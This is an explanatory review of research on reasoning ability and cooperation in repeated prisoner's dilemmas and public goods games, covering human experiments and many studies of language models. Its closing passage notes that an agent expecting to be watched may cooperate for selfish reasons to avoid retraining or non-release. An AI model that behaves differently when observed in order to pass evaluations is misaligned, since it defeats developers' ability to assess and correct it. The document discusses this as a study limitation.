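When players know which round is the last, reasoning ability could either discourage or support cooperation. A player who reasons back from the end may conclude that cooperation is pointless from the start. One who also considers how her partner is likely to behave may cooperate for most of the game and try to defect just before her partner does.

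### Reasoning back from the last round

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma at George Mason University, each player earned $1 per round if both cooperated and $0.25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $1.50 and the cooperator earned nothing.

If two players who care only about money follow backward induction, they defect in all ten rounds and earn $2.50 each, when they could have earned $10 each by cooperating throughout.

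Each step back from the end requires a further assumption. A player only needs to understand her own payoffs to defect in round ten. To defect in round nine, she must also be sure that her partner will defect in round ten whatever she does now. In round eight, she must also be sure that her partner is just as sure about her. By round one, the argument for defecting depends on nine layers of such beliefs, and a little doubt about any of them can undermine it.

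### Why rational players may still cooperate

In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that rational players may cooperate in a game with a known end if they are unsure of each other's options, motives or behavior.

A simplified version with the George Mason payoffs shows how little doubt it takes. A player thinks there is a probability *p* that her partner is a conditional cooperator, even in the last round. Otherwise, her partner will always defect. With *n* rounds left, she can either defect from now on or cooperate until the last round and defect then. If her partner is a conditional cooperator, waiting earns her $0.75 more for each round before the last. If her partner is a defector, waiting loses her $0.25, once. She should wait if

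0.75(*n*−1)*p* > 0.25(1−*p*),

which means *p* > 1/(3*n*−2). In round one, a probability of 1 in 28, or just under 4 percent, is enough. In round nine she needs 25 percent, and in round ten no probability is high enough.

A selfish player also has a reason to cooperate early if her partner is unsure whether she is selfish. If she defects early, she reveals that she is not a conditional cooperator, and her partner will probably stop cooperating. She does better to behave like a conditional cooperator until the end is near, which economists call reputation building. This makes early cooperation safer for everyone, but a good reputation is worth less as fewer rounds remain, so cooperation breaks down towards the end.

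Reputation building is probably only part of the explanation. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) had people play both one-shot and finitely repeated dilemmas, and concluded that neither reputation building nor altruism alone could explain the results.

### Two predictions about ability

A skilled player's best choice depends on when she expects her partner to stop cooperating. The table shows what she would earn in the George Mason game with a partner who plans to cooperate for eight rounds and defect from round nine, or sooner if she defects first.

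| Round in which she first plans to defect | Her earnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3.75 |
| 5 | $6.75 |
| 7 | $8.25 |
| 8 | $9.00 |
| 9 | $8.50 |
| 10 | $8.25 |

A player's best plan is to defect one round before her partner does. If she follows backward induction all the way and defects from round one, she earns less than half as much.

So if skilled players mainly follow the chain of reasoning further, and assume that their partners do too, they should defect earlier than other people and cooperate less overall. If they are mainly better at predicting what their partners will do, they should cooperate through the early rounds and defect slightly before everyone else. Their average cooperation rate could then be as high as other people's, or higher, if less skilled players let cooperation collapse early by mistake. Distinguishing these possibilities requires data from each round,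 not just an average over the whole game.

### What players learn from practice

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) provides the best evidence on how cooperation unravels. It reanalyzes five earlier experiments with 340 players and reports a new one, in which New York University students played 20 or 30 supergames of four or eight rounds.

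In the eight-round game with the more favorable payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90 percent with practice, while cooperation in the last rounds fell. Cooperation dropped off after round six in the early supergames, and after round four or five by the end of the session. Among pairs in which neither player defected in the first round, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier for every ten supergames played.

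Players seem to have learned two things at once. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settled on what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, in which a player cooperates conditionally up to a chosen round and defects from then on. This raised cooperation early in the game. Players also learned to defect a little before their partners, which lowered cooperation later in the game.

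The second kind of learning was slow, probably because starting to defect in a slightly different round would have made little difference to a player's earnings. The researchers fitted a learning model to each player's choices and estimated that the best round to start defecting was the seventh or eighth in the first supergame and the fifth or sixth in the last. When they used the model to simulate much longer sessions, some cooperation remained in the early rounds after 1,000 supergames. With less favorable payoffs or only four rounds, it fell below 10 percent much sooner.

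The experiment also tested the common explanation that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. A longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, so the researchers compared a four-round game with an eight-round game that had worse payoffs. They chose the payoffs so that the break-even share of conditional cooperators was the same in both, at a little over 40 percent. If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, players should have cooperated more in the longer game. Between 40 and 60 percent of players cooperated in the first round of most supergames in both versions, with no significant difference between them.

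The students did not take a reasoning test, so this is only indirect evidence about ability. But if difficulty with backward induction is not why people cooperate, there is less reason to expect that people who find it easy will defect from the start.

### Do experts at looking ahead stop cooperating?

Two teams have studied how chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead, play the centipede game. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass. Every pass doubles the total money, but if a player passes and her partner then stops, she gets less than she would have got by stopping.

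In the version used in *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009), the first player can stop immediately and take $4, leaving $1 for her partner. If she passes and her partner stops, she gets $2 and her partner gets $8. If both always pass, she gets $256 and her partner gets $64. Whoever has the last turn earns more by stopping, so by backward induction the first player should stop at once.

In an earlier laboratory experiment with the centipede game, only about 5 percent of players stopped on the first move. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players stopped immediately, including every Grandmaster.

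Levitt and his co-authors then recruited 206 players at two American chess tournaments. Only 3.9 percent of the first movers, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them, stopped immediately. Both teams paired chess players with each other, and it is not clear why their results differ so much.

Levitt's experiment is more informative about ability because the same people also played a game that tests backward induction and in which they couldn't cooperate. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 is certain to win, because her opponent can't reach 100 in one turn but she can on her next. Reaching 80 guarantees that she can reach 90 in the same way, and so on back to 10. The second player can always win because she can always bring the total to 10 on her first turn.

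Nearly 60 percent of the chess players solved this game perfectly, but none of those who did stopped the centipede game on the first move. At all stages of that game, they passed about 84 percent of the time, almost as often as players who had shown no skill at backward induction.

Passing can be sensible even for someone who cares only about money. If the first player passes and her partner passes too, she can stop on her next turn and take $16. If *q* is the chance that her partner passes, this plan earns more than stopping at once when

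16*q* + 2(1−*q*) > 4,

or when *q* is above about 14 percent. Palacios-Huerta and Volij also had chess players play against students, and found that they stopped immediately less often than they did against each other. This is what one would expect from people who adjust to their partners.

Proto and colleagues cite a similar race game, Hit 15, as evidence that people with higher reasoning scores play closer to what game theory predicts. But in a race game one player's gain is the other's loss, so someone who is good at it may still see the benefit of cooperating in a repeated dilemma. Also, chess rankings measure a specialized skill rather than general reasoning ability.

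### Players with less to remember

A memory experiment provides the clearest evidence of a difference between early and late rounds. In *Cognitive load in the multi-player prisoner's dilemma game*, Duffy and Smith (2013) had 48 students at Rutgers University play 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each time a player cooperated, she lost 20 points and each of the other three gained 20. Before every round, players had 15 seconds to memorize a number, and they earned money for the round only if they recalled it correctly afterwards. The number had two digits for some groups and seven for others.

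| Rounds | Cooperation rate, two digits | Cooperation rate, seven digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 54% | 52% |
| 6–10 | 41% | 39% |
| 11–15 | 51% | 36% |
| 16–20 | 44% | 34% |
| 21–25 | 36% | 33% |
| 26–30 | 21% | 36% |
| All rounds | 41% | 38% |

Over the whole game, the two kinds of group cooperated about equally often. But players with only two digits to remember cooperated more in the middle of the game and much less in the last five rounds. This fits the idea that people who can think more freely are better at judging when to stop cooperating as the end nears. The two-digit players were hardly more cooperative at the start, so they seem to have been better at sustaining cooperation than at starting it, like the higher-scoring pairs at George Mason.

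The drop at the end is the more reliable result. The difference in the earlier rounds is significant in a simple comparison that treats every choice as independent, but players in the same group influenced one another. In three analyses that took the groups into account, the early difference was significant in only one, while the late difference remained clear. But there were only 12 groups, five in the two-digit condition and seven in the seven-digit condition.

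Players who had to remember seven digits recalled them correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for players who had to remember two. The seven-digit players were therefore less likely to be paid for any given round, which might have made them care less about the game. But Duffy and Smith found no link between recalling the number correctly and cooperating in the same round.

A heavier memory load differs from lower ability because the load affected people for an hour or so, while ability also affects what they have learned over many years. Still, because the researchers decided who had to remember what, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with test scores.

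### Higher scorers in a 24-round game

Putterman, Tyran and Kamei, in *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, did measure ability, using a 15-question matrix test. The 80 participants, all Brown University students, took it after playing a public goods game in groups of five for 24 rounds. In each round, players divided 20 points between themselves and a common pot. For each point put into the pot, every member of the group received 0.3 points, so the contributor lost 0.7 points and the other four gained 1.2 in total.

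In the first round, each additional correct answer was associated with a contribution about one point higher, but most of this difference had disappeared by round four. In the half of the groups that played all 24 rounds under the basic rules, the estimated gap between higher and lower scorers shrank to about zero by the end. Higher scorers therefore reduced their contributions faster than other players, but there is no sign that they ended up contributing less.

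Putterman and colleagues suggest that more intelligent players may see the strategic value of encouraging others early on. But skilful timing does not easily explain such a fast decline, because players knew from the start that there would be 24 rounds and still had 20 to go in round four. Higher scorers may instead have tried to get cooperation started and given up when others did not follow.

Kindness explains higher scorers' early contributions less well. Early in the experiment, players also stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group, and these answers counted for money in one extra round. Higher scorers tended to offer less in this task, where they responded to contributions that others had already made.

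In the other half of the groups, players voted every four rounds on a system of fines. Higher scorers chose larger maximum fines in the first vote, but not in later ones. They were not significantly more likely to vote to fine low contributors rather than high ones. Once the fines were in place, reasoning scores no longer predicted contributions.

### Does a known ending make abler people more selfish?

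Experiments that measured ability give little reason to think that higher scorers cooperate less over a whole game with a known end. At George Mason, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that higher-scoring pairs cooperated more. In Spain, higher scorers cooperated more in the first ten-round game and as often as lower scorers by the third. If abler players followed backward induction to its conclusion, we would expect them to cooperate less.

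It is more plausible that higher scorers defect more in the last few rounds, but the main evidence is the memory experiment, which did not compare people of different ability. Even if they do defect more, they may not be more selfish. If two players want only to earn as much as possible, and one forgets that the end is near, the forgetful one will look more generous. To distinguish selfishness from better timing, researchers could remind everyone before the last round that it is the last and ask what they expect their partner to do. If higher scorers still defected more often, even among players who expected their partner to cooperate, lower scorers' poor timing could not explain the difference.

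## Do more capable language models cooperate more?

Researchers also run these games with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A written prompt describes the rules, and the model replies with its move. In a repeated game, each new prompt usually includes the results of earlier rounds.

More capable models do not consistently cooperate more or less than weaker ones. In one-shot games, models trained to reason at length before answering have often cooperated less than models that answer immediately. In repeated games, some newer models cooperate only when it benefits them, much as people with high intelligence test scores at Warwick cooperated less when the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5 than when it was 0.75. Other models hardly respond to how long the game is likely to last.

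No study has varied a model's general capability while holding everything else fixed. A newer or larger model usually also differs in its training data and in how its developer taught it to behave, and either difference could change how it plays. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models than those named below.

### One-shot games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares standard models with reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. Each model made the choice 100 times. The prompt set no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the standard model and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

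| Models | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated, public goods game | Share given away, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every family, but the difference was small for Claude. The Claude pair is also the only one that compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs are separately released models, so their training may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away half its points in the dictator game.

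When Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to write out 15 reasoning steps before choosing, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. Asking for only five or six steps produced most of that drop. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half. These results are better evidence that reasoning lowers cooperation, since the model stayed the same, but a request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong.

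The prompt matters at least as much. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma with the same relative payoffs as Li and Shirado's, but instructed each model to maximize its own points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B then defected almost every time when the game was played once. Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning switched on or off, so a model doesn't need extended reasoning to defect once the prompt gives it a selfish goal. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, far below the 95 percent in Li and Shirado's study. The selfish goal may explain that drop, but *CoopEval* also had GPT-4o reason step by step, which Li and Shirado had found to reduce its cooperation.

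### From one round to many

Tewolde and colleagues then had the same models, with the same selfish goal, play repeated games with δ = 0.8. Each prompt showed the last three rounds. Every model played every other in four kinds of dilemma, three times per pairing. The average payoff rose from 0.07 in one-shot play to 0.59 in repeated play, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

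Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it, so reasoning made no visible difference here either. GPT-4o, the oldest model and the most cooperative in one-shot games, scored lowest in the repeated games (0.50). Cooperation in one-shot games was therefore a poor predictor of a model's score in repeated games, where cooperating could raise that score.

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models did worse in repeated public goods games. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds and ran each combination 100 times. Groups of GPT-4o cooperated almost fully throughout, while groups of o1 cooperated about 20 percent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. But Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the models that the game would repeat, so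 o1 had less reason to invest in cooperation than a student who knew that δ was 0.75.

The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had seven copies of one model play a 15-round game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or one whose members could not, and then decided how many tokens to contribute. The prompt set no goal. Most models played the game five times, but o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini played it only once.

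| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation, and may impair it. The averages for the two types of model support this, but among the three versions of o3-mini, which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, the average contribution rose with reasoning effort. This evidence is weak because there was only one high-effort run. The high-effort group also earned the least of the three, despite contributing the most, and used punishment the most relative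 to rewards.

### Short and long horizons

If a model cooperates because cooperation raises its score, it should stop when the game is likely to end soon. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) tested this in tournaments with 24 players, including two models and ten fixed strategies such as Grim and Tit-for-Tat. After each of five phases, the more successful players multiplied and the less successful ones died out. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end and an instruction to maximize their total score.

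Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing. With these payoffs, cooperation can be worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.5. The table lists the study's cooperation rates and adds the break-even share of conditional cooperators.

| δ | Break-even share | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
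|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 0.25 | cooperation never pays | not tested | 2% | not tested | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than its predecessor in games where cooperation could benefit it and almost never in the others, as one would expect of a more skilful selfish player. GPT-4o mini, also a newer model, instead cooperated most in the game that was nearly one-shot, and it died out after two phases. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed along the way, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between 2 and 96 percent is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

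Several other experiments have found that models barely respond to the horizon. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models cooperated at high rates regardless of the continuation probability or the reward for cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues found no effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they varied δ between 0.7 and 0.9. With their payoffs, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the break-even share from 43 to 11 percent. Among the New York students, a smaller fall in that share went with more than twice as much cooperation.

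These findings may be compatible with Gemini's sharp response. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in both games once δ reaches 0.5, and all of Tewolde's values are higher. Some models may respond to whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not to how risky it is. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) fits this reading. In its experiments, models could pass on gossip about one another and chose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help someone else. Most of them cooperated more as the weight on future rounds rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, and reasoning models responded especially strongly.

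Reasoning models also seem to distinguish more sharply between partners. In *SODE* (2026), they treated generous and exploitative partners more differently than models trained only to follow instructions did. A reminder about the long run, which changed neither the payoffs nor the rules, widened this difference for the reasoning model but had little effect on the instruction-following model. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 tended to give more weight to the partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did.

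As a check, the same study included a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, but the non-reasoning models did not. Some of their choices in real dilemmas may therefore reflect a poor understanding of the payoffs, like the contributions that Lohse's least reflective students made to a computer. The study ran this check only once per model in each condition.

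### A known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, which tested 25 models on 38 games. Most games had ten rounds, and the prompt stated that number. Cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

The most capable models behaved very differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and over 54 percent through round nine, but never cooperated in round ten, the last. This resembles the reputation building that Kreps and his co-authors described. Claude Opus 4.6 started at almost 100 percent and still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the start.

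Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction. Their last-round figure is roughly what ordinary reciprocity would produce. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. If about 59 percent of opponents had cooperated in round nine, this pattern alone would produce 57 percent cooperation in round ten. The model may therefore not have adjusted for the game ending.

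*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested smaller models and found that only the largest cooperated more when the game's end was uncertain than when it was fixed. That model had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and extra training to follow instructions. The others played the same way in both cases. None of the models switched to defection in the last round. Backward induction may therefore appear only in more capable models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, but the behavior of Claude Opus 4.6 shows that not all of them use it.

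Researchers also have to make sure that the prompt specifies when the game ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treated cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent through round 15 as a departure from backward induction. A later version corrects this interpretation, because the prompts did not specify when the game would end.

### Has anyone isolated capability?

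Comparing successive models from the same company is a rough test of whether capability affects cooperation. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o mini to 39 percent for GPT-4.1 mini and 6 percent for GPT-5 mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 29 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 57 percent for Gemini 3. All six models faced the same range of opponents. If greater capability had a strong effect in one direction, the two companies' models should not have moved so far in opposite directions.

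Affonso also found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and he suggests that cooperation may increase with capability. But the larger models played only against fixed strategies, once each, while Haiku also played against other language models, some of which nearly always defected. A model that reciprocates will cooperate less against opponents that defect, so the difference in opponents could explain much of the gap.

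Switching reasoning on or off in a single model has usually made little difference to cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 percent of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 percent of the time with its thinking mode and 29 percent without it. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash were similar. The exception is GPT-4o, whose cooperation fell steeply when Li and Shirado prompted it to reason. The very large gaps come mainly from comparisons between separate models, which are harder to interpret because other differences in training could be responsible.

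In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Seven models played four dilemmas against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds, with δ = 0.99 and instructions to maximize long-term rewards. The researchers ran each setting three times. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21 percent when it could see 80.

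Ma and colleagues similarly found that people cooperated most when their memory was limited. In the models, cooperation largely recovered when researchers replaced the record with an invented one full of cooperation, so the content of the history mattered as well as its length. Removing the step-by-step reasoning often reduced the decline too. When a model reasons step by step, a long record of defections apparently gives it more grounds for defecting again.

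Larger models may be less likely to stop cooperating when they can see more. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma however much it could see. But Gemma-3-12B, which is smaller than both, also kept cooperating.

Training can also change behavior without any obvious change in capability. *Coopshift* (2026) compares two versions of the same models, one trained only on example answers and the other trained further in a way meant to align it with what people want. In three of the games, including a public goods game, the further-trained version cooperated more in one-shot decisions but less in repeated play.

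*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) addresses the question most directly, though in a task where models lose nothing by helping others. Across eight models, the correlation between a general measure of capability and group performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.8. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini reached 50 percent.

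Results from earlier models were just as mixed. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, while the newer Llama 3 cooperated little unless its opponent always cooperated. The survey also reports that in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once, as a player using Grim would.

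### Recognizing a textbook game

Language models learn from text that includes many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma. A model might therefore play well because it has read about the game, or cooperate because people did so in published experiments. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) showed 14 models the instructions for a coordination game and asked what the instructions resembled. The models could identify the type of game and predict its outcome.

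Researchers often try to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls the two moves "blue" and "yellow", which removes the loaded words, but a model can still recognize the payoffs. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization was of little use in their tournaments because they varied the ending and included other language models as opponents. However, textbooks explain that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again, so a model could have learned that rule from them.

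A better test changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with the ultimatum game by paying the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. A player who wants the most points should then reject any offer below 40. Only one of the 12 models set its cutoff correctly, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. The successful model was the only one trained for reasoning. This hints that such training helps models follow the actual payoffs, but a single model can't show whether the training was the cause.

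### Wording and roles

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models react to details that should not matter, such as the layout of the prompt or whether players have names or letters. These changes had a clear effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. But in one of those, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered a model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, more than twice the gap between high and low scorers at Warwick.

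Changes to the content of the prompt or the set-up mattered more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. These included giving the model a selfish or prosocial character, describing the actions as "acting fairly" and "exploiting", and showing it fewer past rounds. Some sensitivity is reasonable, since a good assistant should follow an instruction to play a selfish character. But it means that a cooperation rate depends on both the model and its prompt. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), Mistral Large followed its assigned cooperative or selfish role rigidly in one-shot games and less strictly in repeated games.

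### When the stated reasons and the choice don't match

Most models explain their moves, which gives researchers information they rarely have about people, but the explanations are useful only if they match the choices. Outright contradictions appear to be rare. In a coordination game described in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), the model named one action in its reasoning and gave the opposite as its answer in 29 of 12,600 cases (0.2 percent). One model called hunting the stag the safest choice and then chose the hare.

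Higher figures may come from misreading the explanations. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that using software to search free text for a model's conclusion overstated such contradictions about tenfold. When models had to mark their decision explicitly, the rate was between 0.7 and 1.8 percent.

Explanations are harder to judge when the conclusion matches the move but doesn't follow from the reasons. In the tournament with δ = 0.25, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 percent chance that the match would end and then cooperated because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". Given the payoffs, that was a bad plan for a player trying to maximize its score. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o correctly identify an action as the best regardless of what others did, then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". In both cases the model had the relevant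 facts but reasoned badly from them.

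## What can a cooperation score say about an agent's disposition?

Suppose a developer has a new language model play a prisoner's dilemma, and it cooperates 90 percent of the time. To conclude that the model is well disposed towards others, the developer has to assume that something like concern for the partner produced the cooperation, and that an agent without such concern would have scored lower.

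Neither assumption is well supported for people in repeated games. At Warwick, sorting students by reasoning score produced a lasting gap in cooperation, but sorting them by agreeableness, the measured trait closest to kindness, did not. In the experiment by Dreber and colleagues, generosity to a stranger did not predict cooperation in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. If anything, selfish players were less likely to use Always Defect in those games, though the difference was only marginally significant. Survey answers about kind behavior outside the laboratory did not predict cooperation there either, so cooperation in those games was a very poor measure of generosity.

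### A careful selfish agent and a clumsy kind one

Take two artificial players in the game with payoffs of 48, 12, 50 and 25. Agent S values only its own points and makes the wrong move in 1 percent of rounds. Agent K values each point its partner earns at 0.6 of a point of its own, but makes the wrong move in 10 percent of rounds.

If an agent gives its partner's points a weight *w* above 0.52, cooperating is its better choice whatever the partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 48 + 48*w* and defecting 50 + 12*w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 2/36, or about 0.06. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 12 + 50*w* and defecting 25 + 25*w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is above 13/25, or 0.52. K's weight is 0.6, so K always intends to cooperate.

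Now each agent plays at δ = 0.75 with a partner who uses Grim and never slips, and S knows this. S plans to cooperate until one of its own slips triggers the punishment. The earlier formula for joint cooperation under errors applies, with *q* equal to 0.99 for S and 0.9 for K because only one player slips.

| | Agent S | Agent K |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cooperation rate, repeated game | 96% | 69% |
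| Agent's own cooperation rate, repeated game | 96% | 90% |
| Agent's cooperation rate, one-shot game | 1% | 90% |

The selfish agent has a higher cooperation score in the repeated game but a much lower one in the one-shot game, where it cooperates only by mistake. The gap between the agents also depends on the measure. K keeps cooperating while its partner punishes it, which counts towards its own cooperation rate but not the joint rate, so the gap is 27 points on one measure and 6 on the other.

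We would therefore expect a skilled but selfish agent to score high in a repeated game, while a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes may score low. Changes in score are just as ambiguous. If K's designers cut its slips to 1 percent, its joint cooperation rate would rise from 69 to 96 percent, with no change in how much it cares about its partner. In a one-shot game, greater competence can lower the score, since a version of S that misunderstands the payoffs may look kinder than a later version that understands them.

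But competence probably doesn't explain all the differences between real models. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, scores on coordination games ranged only from 62 to 85 percent, while cooperation rates varied much more. He concludes that each company's training shapes cooperation separately from strategic skill. That is plausible, although coordinating well doesn't show that a model understands which strategies succeed in a repeated dilemma.

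### Which comparisons would tell more?

Experimenters can vary only how much the future matters. Against a partner known to use Grim, S switches from almost never cooperating to almost always cooperating once δ passes about 0.08, while K's cooperation rate stays at 90 percent throughout. Reuben and Suetens used this kind of comparison on people in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* and found that the most common motive for cooperating in repeated games was strategic.

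Language models with similar average cooperation rates can behave very differently in the last round. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, three reasoning models played 20 rounds with scripted partners and cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time overall. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but not if it had a bad one.

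Another option is to let the agent exploit its partner safely. If the agent moves second in a one-shot game and sees that its partner has cooperated, it can't be exploited and has nothing to gain later by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, an agent needs to give its partner a weight of only 0.06 to pass this test. Raising the payoff for exploitation makes the test more informative. K would cooperate if exploiting its partner paid 60 points, but would defect if it paid 80. The payoff at which an agent switches, about 70 points for K, shows how much weight it gives its partner.

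Perrault and Wilder (2026) built a set of such comparisons in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*. They distinguish cooperation that serves an agent's own goals from cooperation that reflects concern for others for their own sake. In their simulation, a model needed credits to keep running and chose between packages of tasks that paid different numbers of credits to it and to another model. They varied the payments, the description of the other model, and whether future partners would see the model's choices.

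GPT Sol 5.6 gave more weight to the other model's credits when its choices were public, which suggests a concern for reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 valued most other models' credits as highly as its own whether or not its choices were public, and the researchers conclude that its cooperation was largely not a means to an end. But Fable was already cooperating almost as much as it could, so making its choices public could hardly have increased its cooperation. A version in which cooperating meant giving up more credits would test this better.

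A third approach is to try to remove the effect of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* had ten copies of a model exchange pieces of information that they needed for their tasks, with instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Sharing carried no penalty. In one condition, the software requested the information automatically, so the model mainly had to decide whether to share. In another, the software shared the information automatically, and the model only had to request the right pieces and submit its work. The table shows results for four of the eight models, as a percentage of the best possible performance.

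| Model | Ordinary play | Asking automated (tests willingness to share) | Sharing automated (tests skill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly in ordinary play, but apparently for opposite reasons. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information, while explicit instructions on what to do helped those that lacked skill.

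The separation isn't perfect. o3-mini did much worse when the software sent requests automatically than when it had to send them itself, which shouldn't happen if automation only removes a source of failure. In ordinary play, it had answered about 95 percent of requests truthfully. Automating the requests may have changed how o3-mini treated them, or there may have been too many for it to handle.

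### How can these tests mislead?

An agent that expects to be watched may cooperate in a one-shot game for selfish reasons. It won't meet its partner again, but its developer can respond to how it plays by retraining it or deciding not to release it. The agent is therefore in effect playing a repeated game with its developer.

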